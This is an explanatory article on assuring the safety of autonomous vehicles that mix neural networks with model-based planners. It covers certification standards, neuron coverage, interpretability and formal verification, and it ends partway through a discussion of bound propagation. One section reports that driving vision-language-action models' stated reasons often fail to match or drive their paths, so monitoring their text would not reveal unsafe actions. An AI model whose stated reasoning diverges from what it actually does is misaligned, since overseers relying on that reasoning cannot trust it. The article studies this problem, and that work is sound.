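# Safety assurance of autonomous systems that combine model-based and deep-learning components

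## What are mixed learned and model-based systems, and what does it mean to assure them?

A mixed system is an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a warehouse robot, that combines learned and model-based components. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. It is nearly always a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with parameters that often number in the millions. A training algorithm adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs fit the examples. A model-based component follows an explicit model that an engineer wrote using equations of motion, control theory, or rules such as the traffic code. Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that the whole system is acceptably safe.

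Mixed systems are now the norm in robotics. *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026), a paper on systems engineering for robots, describes a modern robot as interleaving model-based planners and controllers with learned perception networks and learned policies (networks that choose actions). It reports the same pattern in transport, manufacturing, defence and health care. Much of the literature calls these systems "hybrid", but control engineers already use that word for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, so "mixed" causes less confusion.

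### One cycle of a self-driving car

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), 20 metres behind a delivery van, when the van begins to brake. In the classical design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, the car's software runs perception, prediction, planning and control in turn. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is one example, and its *Node diagram* shows the main programs in its default setup.

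The car's cameras produce an image, and its lidar, a laser scanner, produces a cloud of points with their distances. A neural network turns these data into a list of objects. Some of the networks Autoware supplies use only lidar points, and others combine the points with camera images. The default, according to Autoware's *Reference implementation*, is a lidar network called CenterPoint. The network learned from labelled examples whatever it uses to recognise a van, rather than following a rule that someone wrote.

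Each object list describes a single instant, but planning also requires information about how objects move. A tracker therefore links each new list to the earlier ones and gives every object an identity and a velocity. TIER IV's *multi object tracker* documents an earlier version of the software, in which the tracker pairs new detections with known objects by a matching score, rejects implausible pairs, and updates each object with an extended Kalman filter. This filter is a standard formula that weighs a motion model's forecast against the new measurement. The tracker is model-based, with separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles and cars. The current Autoware tracker outputs results ten times a second by default. Another program predicts each object's possible future paths, with a probability for each](S15). These paths, the map, the traffic signals and the car's own position make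 up the world model.

Planning in modular systems still relies mostly on rules, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), and Autoware's default planner is rule-based. According to the package description on ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, the module that handles the van assumes that the vehicle ahead will slow at a constant rate, calculates where it will stop, and places a stop point on the car's own path with a safety margin before that spot. If the van also travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared (figures chosen for illustration), it needs v²/2a, or 20 metres, to stop, which puts it 40 metres ahead of the car's current position. With a margin of 5 metres, the car must stop within 35 metres, which takes a steady deceleration of about 1.4 metres per second squared. A trajectory follower converts the plan into commands,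 and the brakes engage.

Now suppose the system estimates the van's speed at 12 metres per second when it is actually 10. The same formula gives a stopping distance of 28.8 metres, which puts the stop point almost 4 metres beyond where the van comes to rest. Later cycles will probably correct the estimate, but a proof that the planner computes its formula correctly would not have covered this case, because the error is in the planner's input.

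### Five functions and the case for hybrid design

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes any autonomous agent by five functions, regardless of the technique used to implement them. Perception extracts objects and their relations from sensor data. Reflection builds and updates a model of the surroundings and of the vehicle itself. Goal management selects a compatible set of predefined goals for the current situation, such as avoiding a collision now, overtaking within the next minute, and eventually reaching the destination. Planning computes the commands that serve those goals. Knowledge management maintains a repository of information that the other functions use, such as the top speed of a given type of car, and adds new concepts and goals to it. For safe driving, the cycle repeats on the order of every tenth of a second.

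The scheme changed slightly over time. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) listed the fifth function as self-adaptation, the ability to adjust goals and plans through learning and reasoning. He marked the lower boundary of autonomy with a thermostat, which switches between two modes at two temperatures and whose input needs no interpretation. He also insisted that autonomy belongs to functions rather than particular techniques. This matters for mixed systems because it leaves open whether a network or a hand-written algorithm should perform each function.

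Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, joined what they described as a growing call to combine model-based and learned methods. They proposed "hybrid" design as a way to choose between the two, trading off the trustworthiness of model-based methods against the performance of learned ones. Their simplest example splits one driving task between a network, which reads the speed-limit sign, and a model-based rule, which keeps the car below the limit.

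Sifakis and Harel later argued for combining the two approaches because neither is adequate alone. Model-based engineering requires people to foresee hazards and design a response to each, but a car's environment has too many for this to work. One analysis they cite lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, not counting combinations. A system made only of learned components copes better with variety, but it offers no explanation of its behaviour, and they know of no rigorous way to validate it. They would therefore use neural networks for perception and keep decision-making model-based.

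This argument rests on engineering analysis, and neither paper measures a hybrid design against the alternatives. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* offers some support from practice. It reports that hand-coded stacks have trouble with unfamiliar scenarios and with negotiated manoeuvres such as merging, and that a single large driving network is hard to debug and validate. But Autoware's developers draw the boundary elsewhere. Their roadmap replaces hand-coded modules with networks step by step, including planning, which Sifakis and Harel would keep model-based. Harel and colleagues had foreseen that the boundary would be hard to draw. They wrote that a model-based controller might suit lane-keeping on a clean, well-marked highway and a learned one might suit a sand-covered road, but that some component must then decide which road the car is on, and that component must itself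 be learned or model-based.

### Four arrangements

Engineers can combine the two kinds of component in several ways, which differ in what an assessor has to establish about the network.

In the van example, learned perception gives a model-based planner a list of objects. The assessor can examine the planner directly, but needs evidence that the list is good enough. The evidence must show that the network finds the van and places it within a stated distance of its true position, at a stated rate and in all the conditions where the car will drive. A single missed frame matters little, since the tracker can carry the van forward from earlier frames. Two seconds of missed detections are more serious, because the car covers 20 metres in that time and the planner cannot stop for an object that is not on its list.

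Checking a learned planner's output against rules shifts much of the burden of assurance from the planner to the rules. Autoware 2.0.0 includes an optional network, the Diffusion Planner, which takes the map, the route, the tracked objects and the traffic-light states and produces candidate trajectories. A separate library of rules, acting as a monitor, can reject candidates that exceed the vehicle's limits, cross a forbidden boundary or break traffic-light and crosswalk rules. Autoware's *Architecture design* states that the selector meant to check and choose among candidates does not run yet, so this arrangement is still only a design. If it worked as intended, the network would only have to offer an acceptable trajectory often enough for the car to make progress, provided that a simpler fallback controller could take over when it did not. The assessor would look hardest at the rules and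 the data they use, because a trajectory straight through a van would pass the check if the van were missing from those data.

Engineers can also place a network inside a physics model. The car's shortest stopping distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. Nobody can calculate μ for a wet street from first principles, so a network might estimate it from wheel slip and camera images while the equation stays unchanged. At 10 metres per second, a μ of 0.7 gives a stopping distance of about 7 metres, and a μ of 0.35 gives nearly 15. The assessor then has to examine one estimated number instead of a whole description of the scene. A simple limiter can keep that number within the physically possible range, but a value in that range may still be wrong, so the safety argument also needs a bound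 on the error.

Finally, learned and model-based channels can run side by side. Autoware's emergency braking module, described in TIER IV's *autoware autonomous emergency braking*, predicts the car's path, collects obstacles from the raw lidar points, the object list or both, and estimates the speed of the closest one. It then compares the distance to that obstacle with a calculated safe distance. When the module works from raw points, it can brake for a van that the neural detector has missed. The assessor can then tolerate more failures of the network, as long as they rarely coincide with failures of the other channel. Mud on a lidar that serves both channels would disable them together, which is called a common-cause failure.

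### The terms of a safety argument

A good driving record is not enough to assure an automated car. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what confidence in automated driving depends on: specified operating conditions and safety requirements, scenario-based tests, validation in representative conditions, fallback behaviour, and continued assurance in operation. A million uneventful kilometres by the car behind the van would count as evidence, but an assessor would also want to know how many of them involved a vehicle braking hard, and what the car does when its lidar fails.

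A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim might be that the car can carry passengers on mapped city streets, by day, at up to 50 km/h. The narrower claims supporting it would be that the detector finds stopped vehicles at 60 metres with a stated reliability, that the planner always puts the stop point short of the predicted obstacle, and that the brakes deliver the deceleration assumed in planning. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, and the argument must also show that together they are enough to establish the top claim.

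The conditions in that top claim (mapped streets, daylight, 50 km/h) are the car's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to operate in. A narrow domain makes the argument easier. Sifakis and Harel point out that driving within a geographically fenced area greatly simplifies perception because fewer kinds of situation arise.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a network and the data it receives in use. Snow on the road would be a shift for a detector trained in summer, and would probably also take the car outside its domain. But a shift can also occur well inside the domain, for example when the car encounters a new type of delivery van with mirrored rear doors on a sunny afternoon.

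The car also operates in a closed loop, in which its outputs move it and the movement changes its next inputs. If the detector finds the van half a second late, the car brakes later, gets closer, and receives images in which the van fills more of the frame. Errors can therefore shrink or grow over a few cycles, and an assessor cannot determine which from a count of errors per image. A test on recorded images misses this effect because the recording stays the same whatever the network outputs.

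The safety case therefore depends on a claim about the network, and the usual kinds of support for such a claim are weak. An engineer can read the stopping formula and predict its result for any speed, but the detector is opaque, meaning that it has no human-readable account an engineer could use to predict its output for an unfamiliar van. Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, adds that there are too many possible inputs to test, that even small distribution shifts can disrupt a network, and that a second network tends to share the weaknesses of the first. Conventional certification is hard to apply here because it expects engineers to trace written requirements down to each part. Baras and colleagues observe that industry still inserts networks as black boxes into a model-based framework and constructs the assurance argument afterwards.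 Sifakis and Harel suggest verifying the rest of the system on the assumption that the learned parts are correct, and call the result "relative correctness". They concede that someone must first define what "correct" means for a learned part, and expect the definition to be probabilistic.

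## What does conventional certification need that a neural network does not supply?

Engineers can rarely prove that a large program is free of faults, so safety standards require a development process strict enough to make dangerous faults unlikely. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, follows the principle that adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This principle focuses on how people build the software more than on measuring how often it fails.

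### The V-model

Engineers draw the process as a letter V. The left arm runs down from hazards through requirements and design to code. The right arm runs up through tests of increasingly large assemblies, each checked against the specification at the same height on the left. The module that stops the car behind a braking van can illustrate these steps, using invented requirements.

Conventional certification starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list malfunctions that could hurt someone, such as a failure to brake behind a stopping vehicle. They rate each by the severity of the injury, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Engineers then give each hazard a safety goal with the same level. For the braking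 failure, the goal is "do not hit a braking vehicle ahead".

The engineers refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements on hardware and software. One software requirement might be that the stop point always lies at least 5 metres before the van's predicted resting place. Architects divide the software into small components, each with one clear purpose, and assign this requirement to one of them. A programmer writes the code and records which lines implement which requirement, so that a reviewer can trace the 5-metre subtraction back to the hazard. Other engineers read the code (inspection) or step through it with sample values (a walk-through).

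Testers derive their cases from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those cases exercised. Statement coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter because the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the van is close and slowing", one pair of tests must differ only in closeness and another only in slowing. If a branch never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something the requirements don't call for. The engineers then join the components, test the assembly at each level, and collect the results in the safety case. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, which recommends them more or less strongly depending on the ASIL.

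Aircraft makers follow a similar process. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how a functional hazard assessment rates the loss of each function from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The rating sets a development assurance level from E to A, with A the strictest. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, then requires engineers to trace requirements to code and back, and to meet stricter test coverage criteria at higher levels: statement coverage at C, decision coverage at B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at A. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration began to condense such rules into a few general properties. One that bears directly on neural networks is innocuity, which means that any part of the implementation that the intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

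### A pedestrian detector on the same path

Hazard analysis is the part of conventional certification that applies best to a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, because hitting a pedestrian is a hazard whatever technique does the detecting. But ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, and a network that runs exactly as built but misses a woman in a rain cape has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits. Sifakis and Harel's objection that nobody can foresee every hazard on the road applies here too.

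The safety requirement causes more trouble because its terms are hard to define. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what the phrase "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate. Engineers can settle the distances and the counts, but defining a pedestrian is harder. Salay and Czarnecki try the rule that a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian, but this leaves out a person in a wheelchair. A second rule, that an object eight feet tall or more is very probably not a pedestrian, does not exclude the many shorter objects that are not pedestrians either. The first rule also relies on words like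 "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is. After safety specialists met in 2024, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues reported in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that mapping the meaning of a safety requirement onto a network that processes pixels was still an open challenge.

Developers supply labelled images instead, which Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, calls "specification by example". Unlike a real specification, which covers every input of a kind, including inputs nobody has yet encountered, a training set covers only the images in it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that training cannot replace verification, because it fits the network to the same examples that would have to serve as the standard for checking it.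 They find that engineers can trace "identify pedestrians" up to a hazard, write requirements for the data and check the images against them, but that traceability is lost between the images and the weights, the trained parameters of the network.

In the stop-point module, the line that subtracts 5 metres exists because of one requirement. No weight in the detector can be traced to a requirement in this way, because a typical weight contributes a little to a great many outputs. Nor can anyone show that a weight serves no requirement and is harmless, as innocuity would require. Decomposition also stops at the detector, which has no smaller units that an engineer designed. Researchers might find a group of neurons that responds to legs, but Salay and colleagues warn that retraining can produce a network with similar behaviour and a very different internal structure, which makes an earlier assessment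 hard to reuse.

Inspection and walk-throughs need something a person can read. Some coding rules, such as the one against reusing a variable name, have no counterpart in a network. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 lists for single components do not apply to learned ones. Techniques that treat the component as a closed box, such as testing at boundary values, apply without changes. Fault injection also works, because testers can alter weights at random and observe the effect.

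In Salay and Czarnecki's reading, ISO 26262 treats every failed software test as serious, because programmers can eliminate any software error on a known input. Developers of a detector, however, expect and accept some errors on the test images. Retraining may fix one miss but introduce another elsewhere.

### What neuron coverage measures

Ordinary code coverage is nearly useless here. The program that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and almost any image exercises all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) demonstrated this with ten randomly chosen test inputs, which executed every line of code while activating less than 34% of the neurons. It proposed neuron coverage as a replacement:

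neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The experiment shows that line coverage is a poor measure, but it does not show that neuron coverage is a good one. Neuron coverage results vary widely. On three digit-recognition networks, the full set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%, and reports faulty behaviour that remained undiscovered at full coverage. The choice of network and threshold probably explains much of the difference, so 95% coverage does not mean the same thing for every network and threshold.

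Coverage would still be useful if it rose as tests exposed more errors. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs, but did find one when the test set contained adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared error-causing inputs with inputs that merely contained noise, to separate the effect of error on coverage from that of novelty. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage, so most of the rise came from novelty and very little from error. The study tested language models, so this figure does not transfer to a vision network such as a pedestrian detector.

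The measure has some defenders. Ren and colleagues found that coverage tracked the diversity of a test set in most of their configurations. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which includes a version of MC/DC adapted to networks, recommends such measures to help understand and debug networks. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that generating tests to increase coverage was less effective than following the network's gradients (the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most). But retraining with the gradient methods did not repair the defects found by the coverage-driven tests, so the two kinds of test seem to find different faults.

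*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes the main difficulty with coverage, which a better formula would not remove. High coverage implies that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. If the training images contained no wheelchair users, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to them, and a test set without wheelchair users can still reach 100% coverage. Nobody writes a neuron to meet a requirement, so an inactive neuron cannot expose a forgotten requirement the way an unexecuted branch in a conventional program can.

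### Three deficits

Opacity in the strict sense is only one of three deficits, although people often blame all these failures on it. Other components have one deficit without the rest. A compiled program from an outside supplier may come with a complete specification although the buyer cannot read its code. A small decision tree that classifies pedestrians by height and outline is readable from top to bottom but has no complete specification. A mechanical relay may have well-known failure rates even if the engineer using it has never opened one.

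Without a specification, a safety argument has no standard of correctness. The claim "the detector finds pedestrians" cannot be more precise than the definition of "pedestrian", and a test can only compare the network's output with the label an annotator chose. Whether a child in a toy car or a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian then depends on the labelling instructions.

Engineers cannot inspect a neural network's reasoning, which is opacity in the strict sense, so it is harder to infer from tested inputs how the network will behave on untested ones. They can inspect the stop-point formula and therefore trust it at speeds nobody tested. A detector that finds a pedestrian at noon and at dusk gives weaker grounds for trusting it at the hours between, because nobody knows which features of the images produced the two results. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that developers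 analyse why each test passed, since a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

Safety engineers also need to know how a component fails, how often, and in what conditions, but they lack such a failure model for neural networks. How a detector fails is fairly easy to describe with the guidewords that analysts use for software, which *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists. "Omission" fits a missed pedestrian, "commission" a phantom one, "late" a detection after half a second, and "value" a person placed in the wrong lane. Salay and colleagues argue that learned components have no failure modes of their own, since their faults lead to wrong outputs for some inputs, as most software faults do. That may be right about the form of the failures, but it doesn't establish how often they occur or what triggers them.

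Fenn and colleagues know of no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components. They mention one claim to have done so in aviation, but the method remains largely unpublished. Zeller's team used fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of faults that lead to a hazard, to analyse a small rover that brakes for pedestrians. The trees could show where protection was missing, but the team had no way to assign probabilities to the network's weaknesses.

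Burton's formula shows why a test score does not fill the gap. Let A be the assumptions about the input, such as daylight and a clean lens, and G the guarantee that the output must meet. The component is acceptably safe if

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability of success. The probability depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on the road, and Burton notes that nobody can fully characterise this for driving. Any measured rate is therefore an approximation.

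An average miss rate also does not show how failures cluster. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in each frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in five successive frames is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the detector instead always misses people in one type of clothing, worn by one person in a hundred, and misses no one else, the average is still 1%, but the chance of five successive misses is one in a hundred. The tracker described earlier can bridge isolated misses but cannot help with a person whom the network never detects. Without a failure model, engineers cannot tell which case they have, so they cannot decide how much the tracker, a monitor or a second sensor must contribute.

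Safety standards accept hardware on the basis of failure rates that engineers know and can allow for. Conventional software has no accepted failure rate, and the standards accept it on the basis of a disciplined development process instead. Neither approach suits a neural network well, because much of that process does not apply to it and there is no agreed way to establish its failure rates.

### Is the missing specification the root problem?

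Even if an engineer could read every rule the detector uses to classify images, they would still have to decide whether each rule is correct. For example, one rule might treat upright shapes behind glass as mannequins and ignore them. The engineer would have no document to settle whether that rule is correct when people are waiting in a glass bus shelter. On this view, the main problem is that the task is not fully specified, and the network's opacity is secondary.

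Several works identify specification as an obstacle to certification, though none claims it is the only one. Burton considers a complete specification of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, separate the difficulties that come from the task from those that come from a particular technique. They attribute the "semantic gap", a mismatch between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify, to the task, so a team that programmed a pedestrian detector by hand would face it too. *The missing link* (2021) observes that developers prefer machine learning for perception because these tasks are difficult to specify, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts not needing an explicit specification as an advantage of networks. The lack of a specification is therefore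 part of the reason for using a network. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes developers closing individual gaps with added functions, such as one that recognises sirens, while the semantic gap in general remains.

Salay and Czarnecki roughly estimated how much each of the two obstacles limits the use of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262. For each obstacle, they assessed which methods would still be usable if only that obstacle were present, and gave double weight to those the standard highly recommends.

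| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The lack of a specification rules out about half of the verification methods, meaning reviews and analyses of the design, and about half of the testing methods. Opacity rules out three quarters of the verification methods and almost none of the testing methods. A real pedestrian detector is opaque and lacks a specification, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods can still apply. These figures count methods and do not measure the strength of the evidence each method yields, and they rest on two researchers' judgement about the 2011 edition of the standard. They still suggest that opacity is more than a side issue, since it rules out more verification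 methods than the lack of a specification does.

Salay and Czarnecki also argue that inspection would help even without a specification. Everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians, so a person stepping through a readable detector could spot "bad logic". For example, if most pedestrians in the training images stood on zebra crossings, the detector might come to rely on the stripes. It would still do well in tests on images from the same streets, but a reviewer who could see this reliance would reject the detector without needing a definition of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to show that every feature the network uses is causally connected to the answer, and they give the average brightness of the image as an example of a bad feature. The argument is plausible, but they report no case of a reviewer catching such a fault this way. Inspection also requires an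 account of what the network actually computes, which explanation methods may or may not provide.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) attributes mismatches like the stripes, between the designers' objectives and what a model learned, to the lack of a specification. That seems right about the cause, but a reviewer who finds the stripes has still removed a danger. Without a specification, inspection can show that a detector is wrong, but it cannot show that the detector is correct, because the reviewer may not notice what is missing. A detector with only sensible rules about heads, torsos and legs might overlook a wheelchair user under a blanket, and it would still pass the review unless the reviewer happened to think of such a case.

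When a task cannot be specified completely, engineers can sometimes replace it with one that can. Salay and Czarnecki propose a check at the start of development that requires engineers to program any requirement that can be specified completely, rather than use a learned component for it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be specified completely, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, and it covers pedestrians because every pedestrian is an obstacle. The broader requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things. Salay and Czarnecki give the exception of an unavoidable collision in which the car must choose between two obstacles. A more common exception is ordinary prediction, because a person at the kerb, unlike a litter bin, may step into the road.

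## Can a neural network be explained or formally verified well enough?

To reject a pedestrian detector for relying on the stripes of zebra crossings, a reviewer must first find out that it does. Explanation methods are meant to reveal this by describing what a network responds to in terms people can understand. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set, but does not make the network easier to understand. Either method helps an assessor only to the extent that it predicts what the network will do with untested inputs.

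### Heat maps, concepts and readable models

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the pixels that mattered most to one output. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much a detector's "pedestrian" score would change if that pixel changed slightly. If the map highlights the stripes of a crossing but not the person on it, a reviewer has reason to suspect that the detector is relying on the stripes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening et al., 2018) groups such methods under "instance-wise" explanation, because each result concerns a single input. A map of a photo taken at a crossing does not show how the detector would score the same person on bare asphalt. To find out, an engineer has to edit the photo and run the network again.

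Some saliency maps depend little on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroys its ability to classify. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same, apparently because they mostly trace the edges of objects in the picture. A reviewer could easily mistake such a map for evidence that the network relies on the right part of the image.

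Concept-based methods test a network's sensitivity to concepts that people can name, such as stripes. To use the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2018), an engineer collects images with and without stripes, records how one layer of the network responds to each, and finds the direction in that layer that separates the two groups. The engineer then calculates the share of pedestrian images for which a small step in that direction would raise the pedestrian score. Because this result covers a whole class of images, it predicts more than a heat map does. But it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, so the engineer still does not know whether the detector would miss a person where there are no stripes. The method also tests only the concepts that someone thinks to try.

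In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) rejected explaining a network after training. An explanation that matched the network on every input would be a readable model that could replace it. An explanation that matches on only 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which inputs those are. She recommended models that people can read from the start, such as short lists of rules, and argued that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Such models pass the prediction test because anyone can work through them for a new input.

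The argument for readable models is strong for the parts of a car that handle meaningful quantities. A tracker outputs positions and speeds, and a readable model could use these to decide whether to brake for a van. A single pixel has no such meaning. For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples from training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes a network that predicts named concepts first and bases its answer on them. Both designs make the last step readable, but an opaque network still has to get from the pixels to "resembles this example" or "has legs". A detector would probably fail to recognize a wheelchair user under a blanket during that earlier step.

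### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models generate text to explain their driving. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, produces text about the scene and what the car should do, and then outputs a path. The text might state that the car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. If the path followed from the text, an assessor could predict the driving by reading the text. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, reports that some models derive both the text and the path from shared visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

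Song and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could stay strong without it. They suggested that the reasoning is a by-product of planning and not a cause. Their experiment compared differently trained models, however, and so could not show whether a given model acts on its own text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly on four finished models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the images fixed, edited the text a model had written, and let the model compute a new path from the edited version. Since any change of wording might disturb a path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

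effect of an edit = distance(path after the edit, original path) − distance(path after a paraphrase, original path)

The distance is the average gap between corresponding points on the two paths. For scale, each effect was compared with the effect of blanking the model's cameras.

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with empty filler moved the path by an average of 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing the stated decision moved it by 3.26%. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning. Replacing its decision with a different one had the largest effect of any change of meaning, at 19.46%. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, which is fair relative to the effect of the cameras, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. Replacing the decision also moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path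 by an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a simulator study, VLADriveBench, that ranks the models the same way, with Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shaping its actions and ORION's having no effect on them.

A simpler test checks whether the unaltered text describes the path. Manalu and colleagues selected scenes in which a model's text specified a move to the left or right, then looked at which side the path ended on.

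| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

The two Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. The test itself may cause some of these mismatches, since a car that nudges left on a road curving right can still end up to the right of where it was pointing. The datasets also differ, but AutoVLA scored 66 of 74 on the Alpamayo models' dataset, so the choice of scenes does not explain the gap.

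AutoVLA's stated direction matches its path although the path hardly depends on the text's meaning, while Alpamayo-1.5's path responds to the text but often goes the opposite way. AutoVLA's text and path probably match because both draw on the same reading of the images. An assessor could use the text to predict the path as long as that holds, but would have no reason to expect it to hold in an unusual scene. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a study of Alpamayo-R1 in which small changes to the images altered the car's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the stated reasons stayed the same, so monitoring the text would not have revealed the problem.

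Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason. In every case they inspected, the new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text does depend on the scene. The path did not always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from a nudge right to a nudge left but drove roughly the same path as before.

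Developers are trying to train networks so that their stated reasoning matches their actions more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a reward for faithful reasoning to the usual reward for an accurate path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses rule-based planners as teachers. It records which constraints a planner applied, which manoeuvres it considered and which it chose, turns this record into text, and trains a network to produce both the text and the planner's path. In simulation with three cameras, this detailed reasoning cut the average path error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26. Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the action "by construction". That is true of the teacher, whose recorded steps determined its path. But the trained network only imitates the teacher's text and path, and a lower path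 error does not show that the network's path depends on its text. The edits that Manalu and colleagues used would be a good way to test this.

### What a proof about a network states

Formal verification does not need a readable account. Huang and colleagues distinguish it from testing by its provable guarantee: the method either establishes that a property holds or, in the strictest form, returns a counterexample. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs P, the claim is

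for every x in X, f(x) is in P

A proof of this kind predicts behaviour on untested inputs perfectly, provided that they belong to X.

A tiny network shows where the difficulty lies. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The value of y is never greater than 1, because only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so y is the distance between a and b.

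An exact solver proves that y ≤ 1 by cases. If a is at least b, the first ReLU is active and the second gives 0, so y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The network is linear within each case, so standard methods can check each one quickly. But every ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs can produce up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Good solvers rule out most cases without examining them, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

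Bound propagation avoids checking the cases separately by passing ranges through the network. Since a and b lie in [0, 1], a − b lies in [−1, 1], and its ReLU lies in [0, 1]. The same is true of b − a. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2], so this simple interval method can guarantee only that y is at most 2. The bound is valid but too loose, because the method ignores that the two terms depend on the same inputs and cannot both be large. When a bound is too loose to prove a property, the method returns "unknown" rather than a false proof.

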